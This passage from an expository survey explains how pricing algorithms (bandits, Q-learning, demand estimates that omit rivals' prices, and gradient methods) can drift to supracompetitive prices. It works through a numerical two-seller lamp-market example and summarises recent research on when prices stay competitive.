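Hansen and colleagues looked for the pattern in real prices using the Amazon data of Chen, Mislove and Wilson, who had recorded sellers' prices every 25 minutes during parts of 2014 and 2015. Hansen's team took the two most prominent sellers of each product and kept the 830 products for which both had changed their prices. The correlation between the two sellers' prices tended to be near 0 or near 1, as in the simulations.

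Amazon doesn't publish sales, so the study used the number of new reviews per day as a stand-in for demand. Among the quarter of products whose review counts varied least, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices for the same product. The simulations would predict this, since steady demand means less noise.

Still, this evidence is weak. Hansen and colleagues point out that they could not see the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs, and that the products were not a random selection. Two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler could also raise and lower their prices together without any software. The median correlation was highest, at 0.54, between sellers whom the original researchers had not identified as using algorithms that follow competitors' prices. It was 0.14 when they had identified both sellers as using them. This rules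 out price-matching software as the main cause of the correlation, but UCB-like programs, common costs and human pricing remain possible.

### How much randomness is enough

The ε-greedy result suggests that random trials keep prices down. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, turn this into a set of theorems for bandit sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. They measure how often the rival charged the same price as the seller, separately for each price. Call these shares $m_{0.80}$ and $m_{0.40}$. In the lamp market, a seller's average profit from 0.80 is $0.192\,m_{0.80}$, since it earns nothing when its rival is cheaper, and its average profit from 0.40 is $0.24-0.096\,m_{0.40}$. The high price therefore looks better when

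$$0.192\,m_{0.80}+0.096\,m_{0.40}>0.24.$$

If the two shares are equal, each must exceed five sixths. If the sellers' prices are uncorrelated, the low price looks better whatever the profits in the prisoner's dilemma. Douglas and colleagues say sellers have learned to collude if, from some period on, the high price has the better average for both. This definition is weaker than Harrington's because it doesn't require punishment.

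#### Constant randomness

An ε-greedy seller with a fixed ε never learns to collude in this sense in the long run, provided its rival also uses ε-greedy. Suppose both lamp sellers are at 0.80 and ε is 0.01. Each picks a random price once in 100 periods on average, and half of those picks are 0.40, so each tries the low price about once every two days. Its rival is nearly always at 0.80 at the time, so the seller earns 0.24 and moves to 0.40. The rival then earns nothing at 0.80 and follows. After that, a seller that randomly tries 0.80 almost always earns nothing.

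Douglas and colleagues extend the result to any pair of algorithms that always give every price at least a minimum probability, as long as both sellers' probabilities eventually converge. Without convergence, a programmer could design algorithms that keep randomizing and still learn to collude.

They expect sellers to avoid such algorithms because the algorithms' regret per period never reaches zero. In the lamp market, that loss is small. With ε at 0.01 and its rival at 0.40, the seller loses its profit of 0.144 in one period out of 200, or half a percent of its earnings. The loss would be larger if there were many bad prices to choose from, but a shop could easily accept it in exchange for simple software that keeps adapting.

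#### Randomness that fades

Many algorithms explore at random early on and then stop. The simplest one tests prices at random for a set number of periods and then commits to the best, much as a company does in an A/B test. Two sellers who use it may both commit to 0.80 if their random prices happen to match often enough. The chance of this falls exponentially with the length of the test. For the lamp market, an approximation by Douglas and colleagues puts it at about 12 percent after ten periods and 1.5 percent after twenty, so even a one-day test would make it negligible.

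More exploration does not always prevent high prices. If ε-greedy sellers steadily reduce ε to zero, both tend to discover the low price early and charge it together, which lowers that price's average profit to the competitive level. The high price's average comes from a limited number of early trials, and the rival also charged the high price in only about a quarter of them. If a quarter of the monopoly profit exceeds the competitive profit, the high price looks better and both sellers switch to it. In the simulations, reducing ε more slowly made this threshold sharper but did not remove it.

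The lamp sellers are on the safe side of the boundary because competition earns them 0.144, which is more than a quarter of 0.192 (0.048). Sellers of near-identical products are at greater risk of settling on high prices, because competition leaves them almost no profit. In those markets, fierce early competition later makes the low price look bad.

#### Almost no randomness

Douglas and colleagues prove that two sellers who use the same deterministic rule and break ties in the same way always learn to collude, whatever the profits in the prisoner's dilemma. For UCB, the result holds even with random tie-breaking, provided the exploration bonus is large enough.

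UCB sellers can also reach high prices without being identical or moving in lockstep. When two sellers had different exploration settings, 41.3 percent of 73,000 simulated markets still ended in collusion after 10,000 periods. When one seller started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7 percent of 71,000 markets did, and the length of the head start made little difference. Small changes in the profits or settings could change whether a market ended in collusion, so the outcome would be hard to predict for a given pair of shops. The simulated markets had no noise and their profits were drawn at random, so the percentages don't estimate how often real sellers would collude.

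Noise also mattered in a separate set of simulations with 100 possible prices and logit demand. Without noise, UCB sellers learned to charge 10, the highest price available, when the competitive price was 3. When noise was added, they mostly charged less than sellers who tested prices at random and then committed to one.

### Different algorithms and more sellers

A shop's rival may use a different algorithm. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of four algorithms: UCB-tuned, ε-greedy, a version of Exp3 that never stops exploring, and Thompson sampling. A Thompson-sampling seller keeps a range of plausible average profits for each price, draws one value at random from each range, and charges the price with the highest draw. The five simulated markets had all-or-nothing, linear or logit demand, and in two of them the sellers' costs differed. Sellers chose among 21 prices for 250,000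 periods, or about seven years at fifteen minutes per period, and each experiment had ten runs.

Prices were clearly supracompetitive only when both sellers used UCB. This happened under all three kinds of demand and even when the sellers had different costs, though results varied considerably from run to run. Every other pair of algorithms finished close to the competitive price, with UCB against ε-greedy only slightly above it.

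This seems to conflict with the 41.3 percent that Douglas and colleagues found for UCB sellers with different settings, but randomness probably explains the difference. Every algorithm that Bichler and colleagues tested, except UCB, chooses prices at random to some extent, so each of their mixed pairs contained at least one seller whose trials the other could not mirror. The UCB sellers with different settings were both deterministic. Mixing algorithms may therefore protect buyers mainly because most alternatives to UCB randomize, and two different deterministic algorithms could still settle on high prices.

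UCB's high prices are also less of a problem with more sellers. Bichler and colleagues tested two to ten sellers in the linear market and report that the high prices are much reduced with more than three. The two-price market suggests one reason. With two sellers, both switch prices in the second period, so they always end up with the same records. With three, two sellers may start at 0.80 and the third at 0.40. After all three switch, the third has tried 0.40 against two rivals at 0.80, while the others have each tried it against one rival at 0.80 and one at 0.40. The third seller's records now differ from the others', so it can start to experiment separately from them.

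### Q-learning without memory

Constant random exploration does not prevent high prices for every kind of program. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learning sellers that keep no record of past prices and explore independently with a fixed probability ε. In a prisoner's dilemma, these sellers can cycle irregularly between prices and spend most of their time at the high one.

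The difference comes from how each program estimates profits. The ε-greedy bandit averages all the profits it has earned at a price. Q-learning gives more weight to recent profits and updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. When two Q-learning sellers both move to the low price, each quickly learns how little it earns when its rival's price is also low. Its estimate for the high price still reflects the time when the rival's price was high, and it barely changes because the seller now seldom charges that price. Before long the high price looks better to both sellers, and they return to it.

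Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". As with UCB, each seller makes the statistical error of comparing two prices that it tried against different behaviour by its rival. The error arises under UCB because the sellers' trials coincide, and under Q-learning because their estimates go out of date together. The cycles disappear if the program updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, for example by working out what the prices it didn't charge would have earned.

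#### Updating at different times

In all the simulations so far, sellers change their prices at the same time. Real shops often don't, since a change in stock or a burst of visitors may prompt a price change. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studies two Q-learning sellers without memory that update at random moments, and varies the probability that both update together. Profits rose well above the competitive level with fully simultaneous updates and little exploration, but almost all of that excess disappeared when the sellers updated independently.

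They also ran two such sellers with two prices through 100,000 simultaneous updates, then switched to independent updates. The sellers had been cycling between high and low prices, but after the switch they settled at the low price most of the time. A seller that raises its price now does so alone, earns little while its rival still charges the low price, and goes back to the low price.

Conjeaud and colleagues did not test UCB, but similar reasoning seems to apply. Suppose one lamp seller resets its price seven and a half minutes after the other, and both test 0.40 for one period before returning to 0.80. Each is then the only cheap seller for half of its test. It earns 0.24 for that half and 0.144 for the other, an average of 0.192, the same as when both charge 0.80. Each also spends half of a neighbouring period at 0.80 against a cheaper rival and earns only 0.096 in that period, so the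 low price no longer looks worse than the high one. Starting one program up to about a day before the other, as Douglas and colleagues did, would not have this effect if both still change their prices on the same quarter-hour.

Some markets do synchronize price changes. Conjeaud and colleagues note that Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day since 2001. A platform that processes all its sellers' price changes in batches would have much the same effect. Independent updates also give weaker protection against programs that can see and respond to a rival's current price. In Conjeaud and colleagues' experiments, such programs kept profits high even when they updated independently.

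#### How long the high prices last

Random exploration eventually brings memoryless Q-learning sellers down to the competitive price, but it can take extremely long. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove this for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and all-or-nothing price competition. Sellers that never explore can stay forever at any price they share. If they explore at a small constant rate, they spend almost all their time at the competitive price in the long run. The share of time they spend away from it goes to zero as the exploration rate does, provided that they run for long enough at each rate.

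The delay arises because Q-learning includes future profit in its estimate for each price. After each period, the program moves its estimate for the price it charged towards that period's profit plus the discounted value of its best price. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a lamp seller has been earning 0.192 at 0.80, which makes that price worth 1.92. If the seller then tries a price that earns nothing, the estimate for that price moves towards $0.9\times1.92=1.73$, only a tenth below the best. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would move towards a value only a hundredth below the best.

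Exploration therefore keeps inflating the estimates for prices that should have low ones. When sellers undercut each other, they reach a low price whose estimate is too high, find that it does worse than estimated, and jump back up together. Each cycle corrects some estimates, but further exploration inflates them again. Xu and Zhao find that the time to reach the competitive price grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. This time becomes manageable if at least one seller avoids exploring unprofitable prices.

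This supports the suspicion of Calvano and co-authors that memoryless Q-learning sellers with high profits have failed to learn. But if that failure outlasts the product, buyers pay high prices for as long as it is sold. The result also doesn't carry over to UCB. Xu and Zhao's proof relies on one seller occasionally exploring while the other does not. This never happens between two identical UCB sellers without noise, and their high prices last forever.

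### Which markets are at risk

Bichler and colleagues conclude that the risk of algorithmic collusion is "often overstated" and that most practical bandit algorithms lead to competitive prices. This seems right for independent shops, because they are unlikely to choose the same deterministic rule, update it at the same times and have sales steady enough to keep their trials aligned. There are also often more than two or three of them. The claim about practical algorithms has less support, since the simulations can't show which algorithms shops actually use.

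The conditions are much easier to meet when a few sellers buy their pricing software from the same company. They may then share the rule, settings and update schedule without having asked to, and if the product sells in volume, noise won't stop their prices from moving together. Douglas and colleagues point out that a supplier could cause high prices this way without designing its software to do so. A ban on using competitors' prices, which some economists have proposed, would not prevent this, because these programs never use competitors' prices.

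A supplier could easily reduce the risk by adding independent random trials, but the sellers who use its program would have little reason to want them. Two lamp sellers earn 0.192 each at the high price, but about 0.144 each once both explore at random in 1 percent of periods. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies this incentive for memoryless Q-learning. In his model, each owner first chooses how much its program explores, knowing what the programs will earn in the long run. He proves that in every equilibrium both owners earn more than they would under competition. In his simulations, the owners choose more exploration than would maximize their joint profit, because the one that explores more gains at its rival's expense. This lowers their profits somewhat, but not to the competitive level.

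## Demand estimates that leave out rivals' prices

Many pricing systems fit a demand curve to the seller's past prices and sales, then charge the price that is most profitable on that curve. A seller can learn faster this way than with a bandit algorithm, which compares prices one by one, because its sales at 0.50 also help it predict sales at 0.55. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, argue that firms use such systems far more than Q-learning, and that the systems often leave out competitors' prices. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call a seller "oblivious" if its demand model leaves out these prices.

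### How the omitted price changes the estimate

Suppose both lamp sellers are oblivious. Sales are really $0.48 - 0.9p + 0.6q$, but each seller fits a straight line in its own price $p$. Let $r$ be the average amount by which the rival's price was higher for each unit by which the seller's own price was higher. If the average prices in the data are $\bar p$ and $\bar q$, the rival's price is on average $\bar q + r(p-\bar p)$. Putting this into the true demand gives the line that the seller will fit:

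$$\text{sales} = \big[0.48 + 0.6(\bar q - r\bar p)\big] - (0.9 - 0.6r)\,p.$$

For example, if only one seller raises its price by 0.10, it loses 0.09 units of sales. If its rival's price tends to be 0.05 higher at the same time, so $r$ is 0.5, the seller regains 0.03 units and records a loss of only 0.06. It has no data on the rival's price, so it treats 0.06 as the full effect of its own increase.

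The most profitable price on a straight line is the intercept divided by twice the slope (ignoring its minus sign). Prices come to rest when this calculation returns the price that both sellers are already charging:

$$p = \frac{0.48 + 0.6(1-r)p}{2(0.9-0.6r)}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{0.48}{1.2-0.6r}.$$

| $r$ | Fitted slope | Resting price | Profit per seller | Gain from switching to the best reply |
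|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.007 |
| 0 | −0.9 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.533 | 0.171 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | −0.42 | 0.667 | 0.187 | 0.028 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.064 |

The last column is each seller's external regret per period. As with UCB, this regret doesn't show up in the seller's own records. At a price of 0.533, the fitted line predicts sales of 0.32 units, which is exactly what the seller sells.

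When $r$ is positive, demand looks less responsive to price than it is, so sellers charge too much. Hansen and colleagues can give the opposite impression when they write in their abstract that misspecified models "overestimate the own price sensitivity". They mean the signed coefficient, so an estimate of −0.3 would be an overestimate if the true value were −0.9. A seller that overestimated how strongly buyers respond to price would charge too little.

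In their online appendix, Hansen and colleagues find that uncorrelated prices lead to the competitive price and perfectly correlated prices lead to the monopoly price. They call this intuition "almost correct" because it takes the correlation as given, although the sellers' own algorithms produce it.

### A continuum of resting prices

Researchers in revenue management had conjectured that leaving out rivals' prices might be harmless, since sellers estimate their models from data collected under competition. *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly*, by Meylahn and den Boer (2022), calls this the market-response hypothesis and proves a case in which it holds. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), had found that whether it holds depends on what the sellers know at the start.

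If the lamp sellers know that the slope is −0.9 and estimate only the intercept, each seller's estimate includes the effect of the rival's average price. Each then sets the best price against that average, and prices converge to 0.40. If they instead know that the intercept is 0.48 and estimate only the slope, they end up charging the monopoly price of 0.80, because two sellers at the same price $p$ each sell $0.48-0.3p$ and so infer a slope of −0.3.

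If they have to estimate both, the outcome depends on their first few prices. Suppose both sellers charge 0.633 in the first period. In the second, one charges 0.433 and the other 0.533, and in the third they swap. Each seller's prices average 0.533, and $r$ is 0.5 for both. Each then fits the line $0.64-0.6p$ and charges 0.533. Its sales at that price lie exactly on the line, so it never has a reason to change its estimate. Other opening prices could keep the lamp sellers at any price from 0.267, well below the competitive level, to 0.80.

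Cooper and colleagues also show that sellers can earn more with these incorrect models than in the Nash equilibrium. But they find a continuum of prices where sellers could settle only in markets where demand has no noise and sellers don't deliberately test prices. Baek and colleagues point out that constructing a history for each of these prices shows which prices can last, but not which ones sellers are likely to reach.

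### Exploring first and exploiting later

Baek and colleagues study identical sellers with linear demand and random shocks. For the first $K$ periods, each seller independently draws prices at random around its own average. In each of the next $T$ periods, each seller refits a demand line to all of its own data and charges the most profitable price according to that line, without experimenting further. The first phase could represent either a planned experiment or a history of manual pricing.

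Independent trials make $r$ close to zero, but $r$ rises when both sellers act on their estimates, and this can keep prices above the competitive level. Suppose both lamp sellers have tested prices around 0.50 for 100 periods, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and ignore noise and chance correlation. Each seller's estimated demand line gives a best price of 0.433, the best reply to 0.50, so both cut their prices by 0.067 in the same period. This cut is more than three times the standard deviation of the trials, and it raises $r$ to 0.10 across all 101 periods. The next two prices are 0.446 and 0.454, and prices keep rising until they settle a little below 0.50.

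The correlation doesn't fade, because once all sellers charge less than their own past averages, none of them can be the first to go back above its average. Each new set of prices therefore adds to the positive correlation. The same is true when all sellers charge more than their past averages.

Baek and colleagues prove that long-run prices are supracompetitive if the sellers' average test prices are all above their best replies to their rivals' average test prices, or all below. Lamp sellers who test around 0.50 and 0.45 meet this condition because both prices are above the best replies, 0.417 and 0.433. If the second seller tests around 0.42 instead, the condition fails because that price is below its best reply while the first seller's is still above. If two sellers' averages are equally likely to fall anywhere in a band around the competitive price, the chance of meeting the condition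 is at least a quarter in any market and at least a third with the lamp market's demand. The theorem applies in the limit as both phases grow long. When the averages are below the best replies, prices take some time to rise above the competitive level.

How high prices go depends on which prices the sellers tested. Suppose all sellers run very small trials around the same price, then exploit what they learned for a very long time. If that price is between the competitive and monopoly prices, their prices stay there. If it is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, their prices end up at the monopoly price, or at the highest price allowed if that is lower.

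Testing very low prices leads to the highest ones because prices then have to rise further to reach a resting price. Lamp sellers who tested around 0.50 need only a small joint movement to raise $r$ to 0.4, which makes 0.50 a resting price. Sellers who tested around 0.30 have to climb together to at least 0.40, because there is no lower resting price when $r$ is positive. This climb is much larger than the price changes in their trials, so it dominates the data and pushes $r$ towards 1. The theorem assumes a price cap low enough to rule out negative expected sales. In the lamp market this cap is 0.533, so prices would stop there.

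#### Simulated markets and Boston rents

The outcome depends more on chance when phases are shorter and demand is noisy. In one simulated market, the competitive price was 0.667 and the monopoly price was 1. Two sellers tested prices around 0.66 for 100 periods, then used what they had learned to set prices for the next 9,900. Prices stayed near the competitive level in about a quarter of 2,500 runs and moved close to the monopoly level in the rest.

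Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rents in the Boston area, using demand estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim. The market had 801 rentals, each priced by an independent seller who fitted a logit demand curve that left out rivals' rents. The researchers set the sellers' costs so that the observed rents were the Nash equilibrium, which put monopoly rents about 25 percent higher. After 50 periods of testing and 450 of exploitation, the median rent was above the competitive level for most of the starting points they tried. Even the tenth percentile was above it unless the sellers had tested close to competitive rents. Rents could also rise quickly. When sellers tested for only ten periods at about 20 percent below the competitive level, nearly all rents were well above that level five periods later.

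UCB's high prices largely disappeared with more than three sellers, but these results show that oblivious sellers can reach high prices even when there are hundreds of them. The results don't show that actual Boston rents are too high, since the calibration assumes that they are competitive. The simulated sellers also all stop testing in the same period, having tested at roughly the same percentage above or below the competitive rent. Baek and colleagues call the shared length of the test phase a simplification, but it may affect the results, because the first large joint movement happens when all the sellers start to exploit at once. A landlord who adopted the software two years after the neighbours would not make that first move with them.

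### Experiments that continue

Larger independent trials brought prices closer to the competitive level in these simulations because they diluted the joint movements. This suggests that sellers should keep experimenting. For a single seller, the best total amount of price variation grows roughly with the square root of time, so the trials gradually shrink. Wu and Zeevi show that this is too little to bring prices reliably to the competitive level when all sellers are oblivious and fit their lines to all past data. Three of their simulated runs with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price and in between. If the trials never shrink, prices converge to the competitive level, apart from the trials themselves, which permanently cost the sellers some revenue.

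In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, Light and Wang (2026) show that sellers reach the competitive price even when their price trials shrink over time, provided the trials are independent. The sellers work in batches. During a batch, each seller keeps a base price and repeatedly tries small changes around it. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone and moves its base price some or all of the way to the optimal price implied by that line before starting the next batch. Over time, the batches get longer and the trial price changes get smaller.

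Light and Wang's sellers can explore about as much in total as Wu and Zeevi's do in the square-root case, so the different results probably come from the data that sellers keep. Light and Wang's sellers change their base prices only between batches and discard the old data. If both lamp sellers cut their base prices from 0.50 to 0.433, no regression compares sales before and after the cut. The sellers in Wu and Zeevi and in Baek and colleagues keep every past price, so joint price movements continue to bias their estimates. A shop could apply this by comparing test prices only within the same short window.

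#### Conjectural variations

If the trials in Light and Wang's model are correlated, prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, each seller charges the price that would be best if its rivals' prices moved by a certain amount whenever it changed its own. That amount is the seller's conjecture. With a conjecture of $r$, a lamp seller's price satisfies

$$(0.48-0.9p+0.6q) + p\,(-0.9+0.6r) = 0.$$

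The first term is what the seller gains on its current sales by raising its price slightly, and the second is what it expects to lose because its sales change. Setting $p=q$ gives the same resting price as before, $0.48/(1.2-0.6r)$, which is the Nash equilibrium price when the conjecture $r$ is 0 and the monopoly price when it is 1.

Economists have used this concept since the 1920s, but critics object that it treats conjectures as psychological beliefs that may have nothing to do with how rivals behave. Light and Wang avoid this objection because their sellers have no beliefs about rivals at all. The conjecture is the correlation in the test data, measured as

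$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{own trials, rival's trials})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{own trials})}.$$

Suppose each lamp seller tests a high price half the time and a low price the other half, and the two sellers' choices match in three periods out of four. The rival then tests the high price 75 percent of the time when the seller does, and 25 percent of the time when the seller tests the low price. The difference between these two rates is $r = 0.5$, and prices converge to 0.533.

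The conjecture is zero, and prices are competitive, mainly when each seller either includes all its rivals' prices in its regression or runs trials that are uncorrelated with those of the rivals it leaves out.

Including only some rivals' prices can push prices below the competitive level. Suppose two small shops both track a large shop's price but not each other's. The small shops' price trials have a correlation of 0.2 with each other and 0.6 with the large shop's, and all three shops' trials vary by the same amount. Once each small shop's regression accounts for the large shop's price, its conjecture about the other small shop is $(0.2-0.6^2)/(1-0.6^2) = -0.25$. Tracking more rivals' prices therefore doesn't always bring prices closer to the competitive level, though here the error benefits buyers.

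#### Conditions and speed

The convergence theorem requires a seller's sales to depend strongly enough on its own price compared with its rivals' prices. In the lamp market, this means $0.6(1+3r) < 1.8$, or $r$ below two thirds, so the theorem covers resting prices up to just under 0.60. Prices can also converge when $r$ is higher. When $r$ is 1 and each seller moves only halfway to the recommended price, any gap between their base prices halves after every batch, and both prices approach 0.80. If both move all the way, the gap doubles instead. Light and Wang also prove that the conjectures still determine the direction of price changes when the condition fails, even if prices never settle.

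When the condition holds, the average squared distance from the resting price shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of periods, so halving the typical distance takes about sixteen times as many periods. This rate requires all sellers to use the algorithm with tests of the same size, which must shrink roughly in proportion to one over the fourth root of the batch length. Batches must also grow by a constant factor that isn't too large, and the correlations within each batch must settle quickly enough.

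This rate applies to whichever equilibrium the correlations produce. The guaranteed rate is the same for two sellers with $r = 0.5$, whose prices approach 0.533, as for two with independent trials, whose prices approach 0.40. Proof that a pricing algorithm converges quickly is therefore not evidence that it converges to a competitive price.

Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) also study two oblivious sellers who fit straight lines. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç derive a stability condition under which prices converge to the competitive level. They also trace higher prices to correlated exploration and to a difference in how quickly the two sellers' algorithms respond.

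### Where correlated experiments could come from

Light and Wang list several ways independent sellers' price trials could become correlated. Sellers may share repricing software. Amazon also limits how often software can request data and change prices, which encourages sellers to update in batches, often on the hour or at similar times. Light and Wang cite Musolff, who found repricing tools on Amazon that routinely reset prices at night. A sudden change in demand could lead many programs to start experimenting again at once, and sales events such as Black Friday move many prices in the same direction.

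Shared timing alone doesn't make $r$ positive. If two programs both change prices at noon but each tosses its own coin to choose a high or low price, $r$ is still zero. The trial prices have to move in the same direction, as they would if both programs always tested lower prices at night. Black Friday clearly has this effect, but a shared update schedule may not.

Demand shocks that affect both sellers can also bias the estimates more directly. If both sellers raise prices when demand is strong, high prices coincide with high sales, and buyers look less responsive to price than they are. Light and Wang rule this out by assuming that demand shocks are independent of the price trials.

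Partly shared software barely raises prices unless it links the sellers' tests closely. Suppose a repricing service marks half of all periods as test windows, and each lamp seller charges its test price in 65 percent of the periods inside a window and 35 percent of those outside. In Light and Wang's model of shared software, $r$ is then the square of the 30-point difference, or 0.09, and the resting price is 0.42. If the shares are 85 and 15 percent, $r$ is 0.49 and the resting price is 0.53, a third higher than it would be with no link between the sellers.

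A single AI model that advises competing shops could link their prices much more closely. Wu and Zeevi describe a 2026 model by Cao and Hu in which a shared AI produces supracompetitive prices by correlating the sellers' prices. In the lamp market, suppose both shops test the prices that the AI suggests and fit demand curves to the results. If the suggestions vary equally for both shops, $r$ is the share of the variation that is common to both. Prices settle at 0.667 when $r = 0.8$ and at 0.80 when both shops always get the same suggestion. As with UCB, independent randomness would help keep prices competitive, and so would including the other shop's price in each demand curve.

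It is hard to say how large $r$ is in real markets, and Light and Wang leave measuring it to future work. Measuring it would take price records from several competing sellers, which an individual shop seldom has. A platform or a large repricing service could calculate it much more easily because it already has many competing sellers' test prices.

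## Algorithms designed to reach the equilibrium price

Some researchers look for algorithms that provably reach the competitive price. Their sellers include rivals' prices in the demand model, adjust their own price in whichever direction seems to raise profit, or do both. Sellers may not want to use such algorithms, because ignoring rivals sometimes leads to higher profits for all sellers.

Including the rival's price removes the bias from omitting it, but the seller still has to vary its own price independently of the rival's. Suppose a lamp seller's rival always charges the best reply to the seller's price $p$, which is $0.267 + p/3$. The seller's sales then always equal $0.64 - 0.7p$. Its data fit the true model, in which its own price has a coefficient of −0.9 and the rival's has 0.6, but they fit equally well a model in which the rival's price has no effect. When one seller pursues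 its best price, it spoils the other's experiment, a conflict that Li, Shi and Mehrotra (2026), in *LEGO*, call perhaps the most significant challenge.

### Following the slope of profit

Their solution is to test first and optimize later. LEGO stands for "least-squares estimation then gradient optimization", and the gradient is the slope of profit, the rate at which a seller's profit changes as it raises its price while its rival's stays the same. For a lamp seller this is

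$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial p} = 0.48 - 1.8p + 0.6q = \text{sales} - 0.9p.$$

The right-hand form is convenient because sales already reflect the rival's price. A seller who knows its own coefficient, 0.9, can work out the slope from its own price and sales alone. Each seller does the following:

1. It charges random prices for a number of periods proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of periods. For a year of fifteen-minute periods, $\sqrt{T}$ is 187, or about two days.
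2. It fits a line to its own sales, using all sellers' prices, and keeps the estimate of its own coefficient.
3. In each later period $t$, it estimates the slope by subtracting this coefficient times its price from its sales.
4. It changes its price by the slope times a step size of $\zeta/t$, where $\zeta$ is a constant, and returns to step 3.

Suppose both lamp sellers have estimated 0.9 correctly, end their tests at 0.80 and set $\zeta$ to 1. Each sells 0.24 units, so the slope is $0.24 - 0.72 = -0.48$, and both cut their price by $0.48/188$, about a quarter of a cent. Without noise, the price falls to about 0.465 after a week, 0.414 after a month and 0.401 by the end of the year. At 0.40 the slope is $0.36 - 0.36 = 0$, so the price stays there.

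The later steps can't correct a bad estimate from step 2. If both sellers estimate the coefficient as $b$, they stop at a price of $0.48/(0.3+b)$, where sales equal $b$ times the price. If their estimate is 10 percent too low, they stop at 0.432.

Li, Shi and Mehrotra prove that if every seller uses LEGO, the expected squared distance between the final prices and the competitive prices shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which matches Light and Wang's rate apart from logarithmic factors. Most of the remaining error comes from estimating the coefficient. Sellers who already know it can skip the tests, and the squared distance then shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. A seller's main difficulty is therefore not knowing how its own price affects its own sales, which matters much more than not seeing rivals' sales or future prices.

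The theorem also shows that each seller's average profit approaches what it would have earned by charging the best reply to its rivals' actual prices in every period, which is a stricter test than external regret. This does not contradict Blum and Mansour's proof that no algorithm can guarantee such a result when the environment can change in any way. Here, each seller's rivals also use LEGO, so their prices settle down and become easy to reply to.

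The theorem has several conditions:

- **Demand** is linear, and a seller's own price affects its sales at least as much as all its rivals' prices together. A seller's price must also affect its own sales at least as much as it affects all its rivals' sales combined. The lamp market meets both conditions, since 0.9 is more than 0.6.
- **Noise** averages zero, has limited variance and is independent from one period to the next. A shock may hit several sellers at once.
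- **Price tests** may be correlated, but no seller's test price can be an exact linear combination of the others'. Test prices with a correlation of 0.5 take oblivious lamp sellers to 0.533, but LEGO sellers still reach 0.40 because they include each other's prices.
- **Every seller** uses LEGO, sees its rivals' prices and knows roughly how long it will be selling. The sellers need not test for the same length of time, and in the lamp market their step sizes may differ by a factor of almost five.

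The last condition is the least realistic. Li, Shi and Mehrotra leave markets with a mix of algorithms to future research because such markets are hard to track. If one lamp seller used LEGO and the other kept its price at 0.80, the first would move its price towards 0.533, its best reply to that price.

### Gradient methods that need less or more information

A seller can estimate the slope of its profit with respect to price without seeing its rivals' prices. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds on a method that needs only one profit figure for each estimate. The seller tosses a coin to decide whether to charge slightly more or slightly less than its current price. To estimate the slope, it divides the resulting profit by the size of the price change and reverses the sign if it charged less.

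Suppose both lamp sellers charge 0.80, and one tries 0.85 or 0.75 while the other keeps its price. The first seller earns 0.166 at 0.85 and 0.214 at 0.75. It estimates the slope of its profit by dividing what it earns by the price change, which gives either 3.32 or −4.28. These average to the true slope, −0.48, but each is far off, so the seller has to adjust its price in small steps for the errors to cancel out.

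Lin and colleagues prove that prices still converge to the Nash equilibrium if every seller uses their version of the method. Their proof assumes a "strongly monotone" game, which in the lamp market means roughly that the slope of a seller's profit depends more on its own price than on its rival's. The squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ in the best earlier result.

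The sellers' coin flips must be independent. If both sellers always tried 0.85 or 0.75 together, each would earn 0.191 either way. Their estimates would average zero, and they would have no reason to leave 0.80. Correlated experiments can therefore cause the same problem here as for oblivious demand estimates.

Two other papers assume that sellers know the slope exactly, and add shoppers who compare today's price with prices they remember. *No-regret Learning in Price Competitions under Consumer Reference Effects* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang, 2020) studies two firms with linear demand and proves that prices converge to an equilibrium if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In one example, the equilibrium prices are 1.41 and 1.28, and both firms start at 1. With steps of $1/t$, prices reach the equilibrium in about 20 periods. With a constant step size of 0.6, they oscillate indefinitely.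 Steps of $0.1/t^2$ shrink too fast, and prices stall below the equilibrium at 1.21 and 1.18, although the first firm could earn more by charging 1.40. Firms that started above the equilibrium could presumably stall above it.

*No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand* (Guo, Ying and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for logit demand, where the usual convergence conditions fail. Each firm can use its own price and market share to calculate the slope it needs, but it must already know how strongly its buyers respond to prices. Li, Shi and Mehrotra object that real sellers see noisy sales and don't know the slope exactly. They also report that Goyal, Li and Mehrotra studied logit sellers who know their own price sensitivity, and proved a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which is weaker than LEGO's.

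In *Competitive Demand Learning*, Yang, Lee and Chen (2020) deal with noise by coordinating the sellers, who change prices on a common schedule and share their demand estimates. The mechanism uses these estimates to calculate everyone's equilibrium price. In the 2024 version, as Li, Shi and Mehrotra describe it, a virtual central planner has one seller at a time test a higher price. This keeps sellers from spoiling each other's experiments, and the authors prove that prices converge. But the arrangement would be risky in practice, because anyone who knows both lamp sellers' demand curves can calculate the monopoly price of 0.80 as easily as the competitive price of 0.40.

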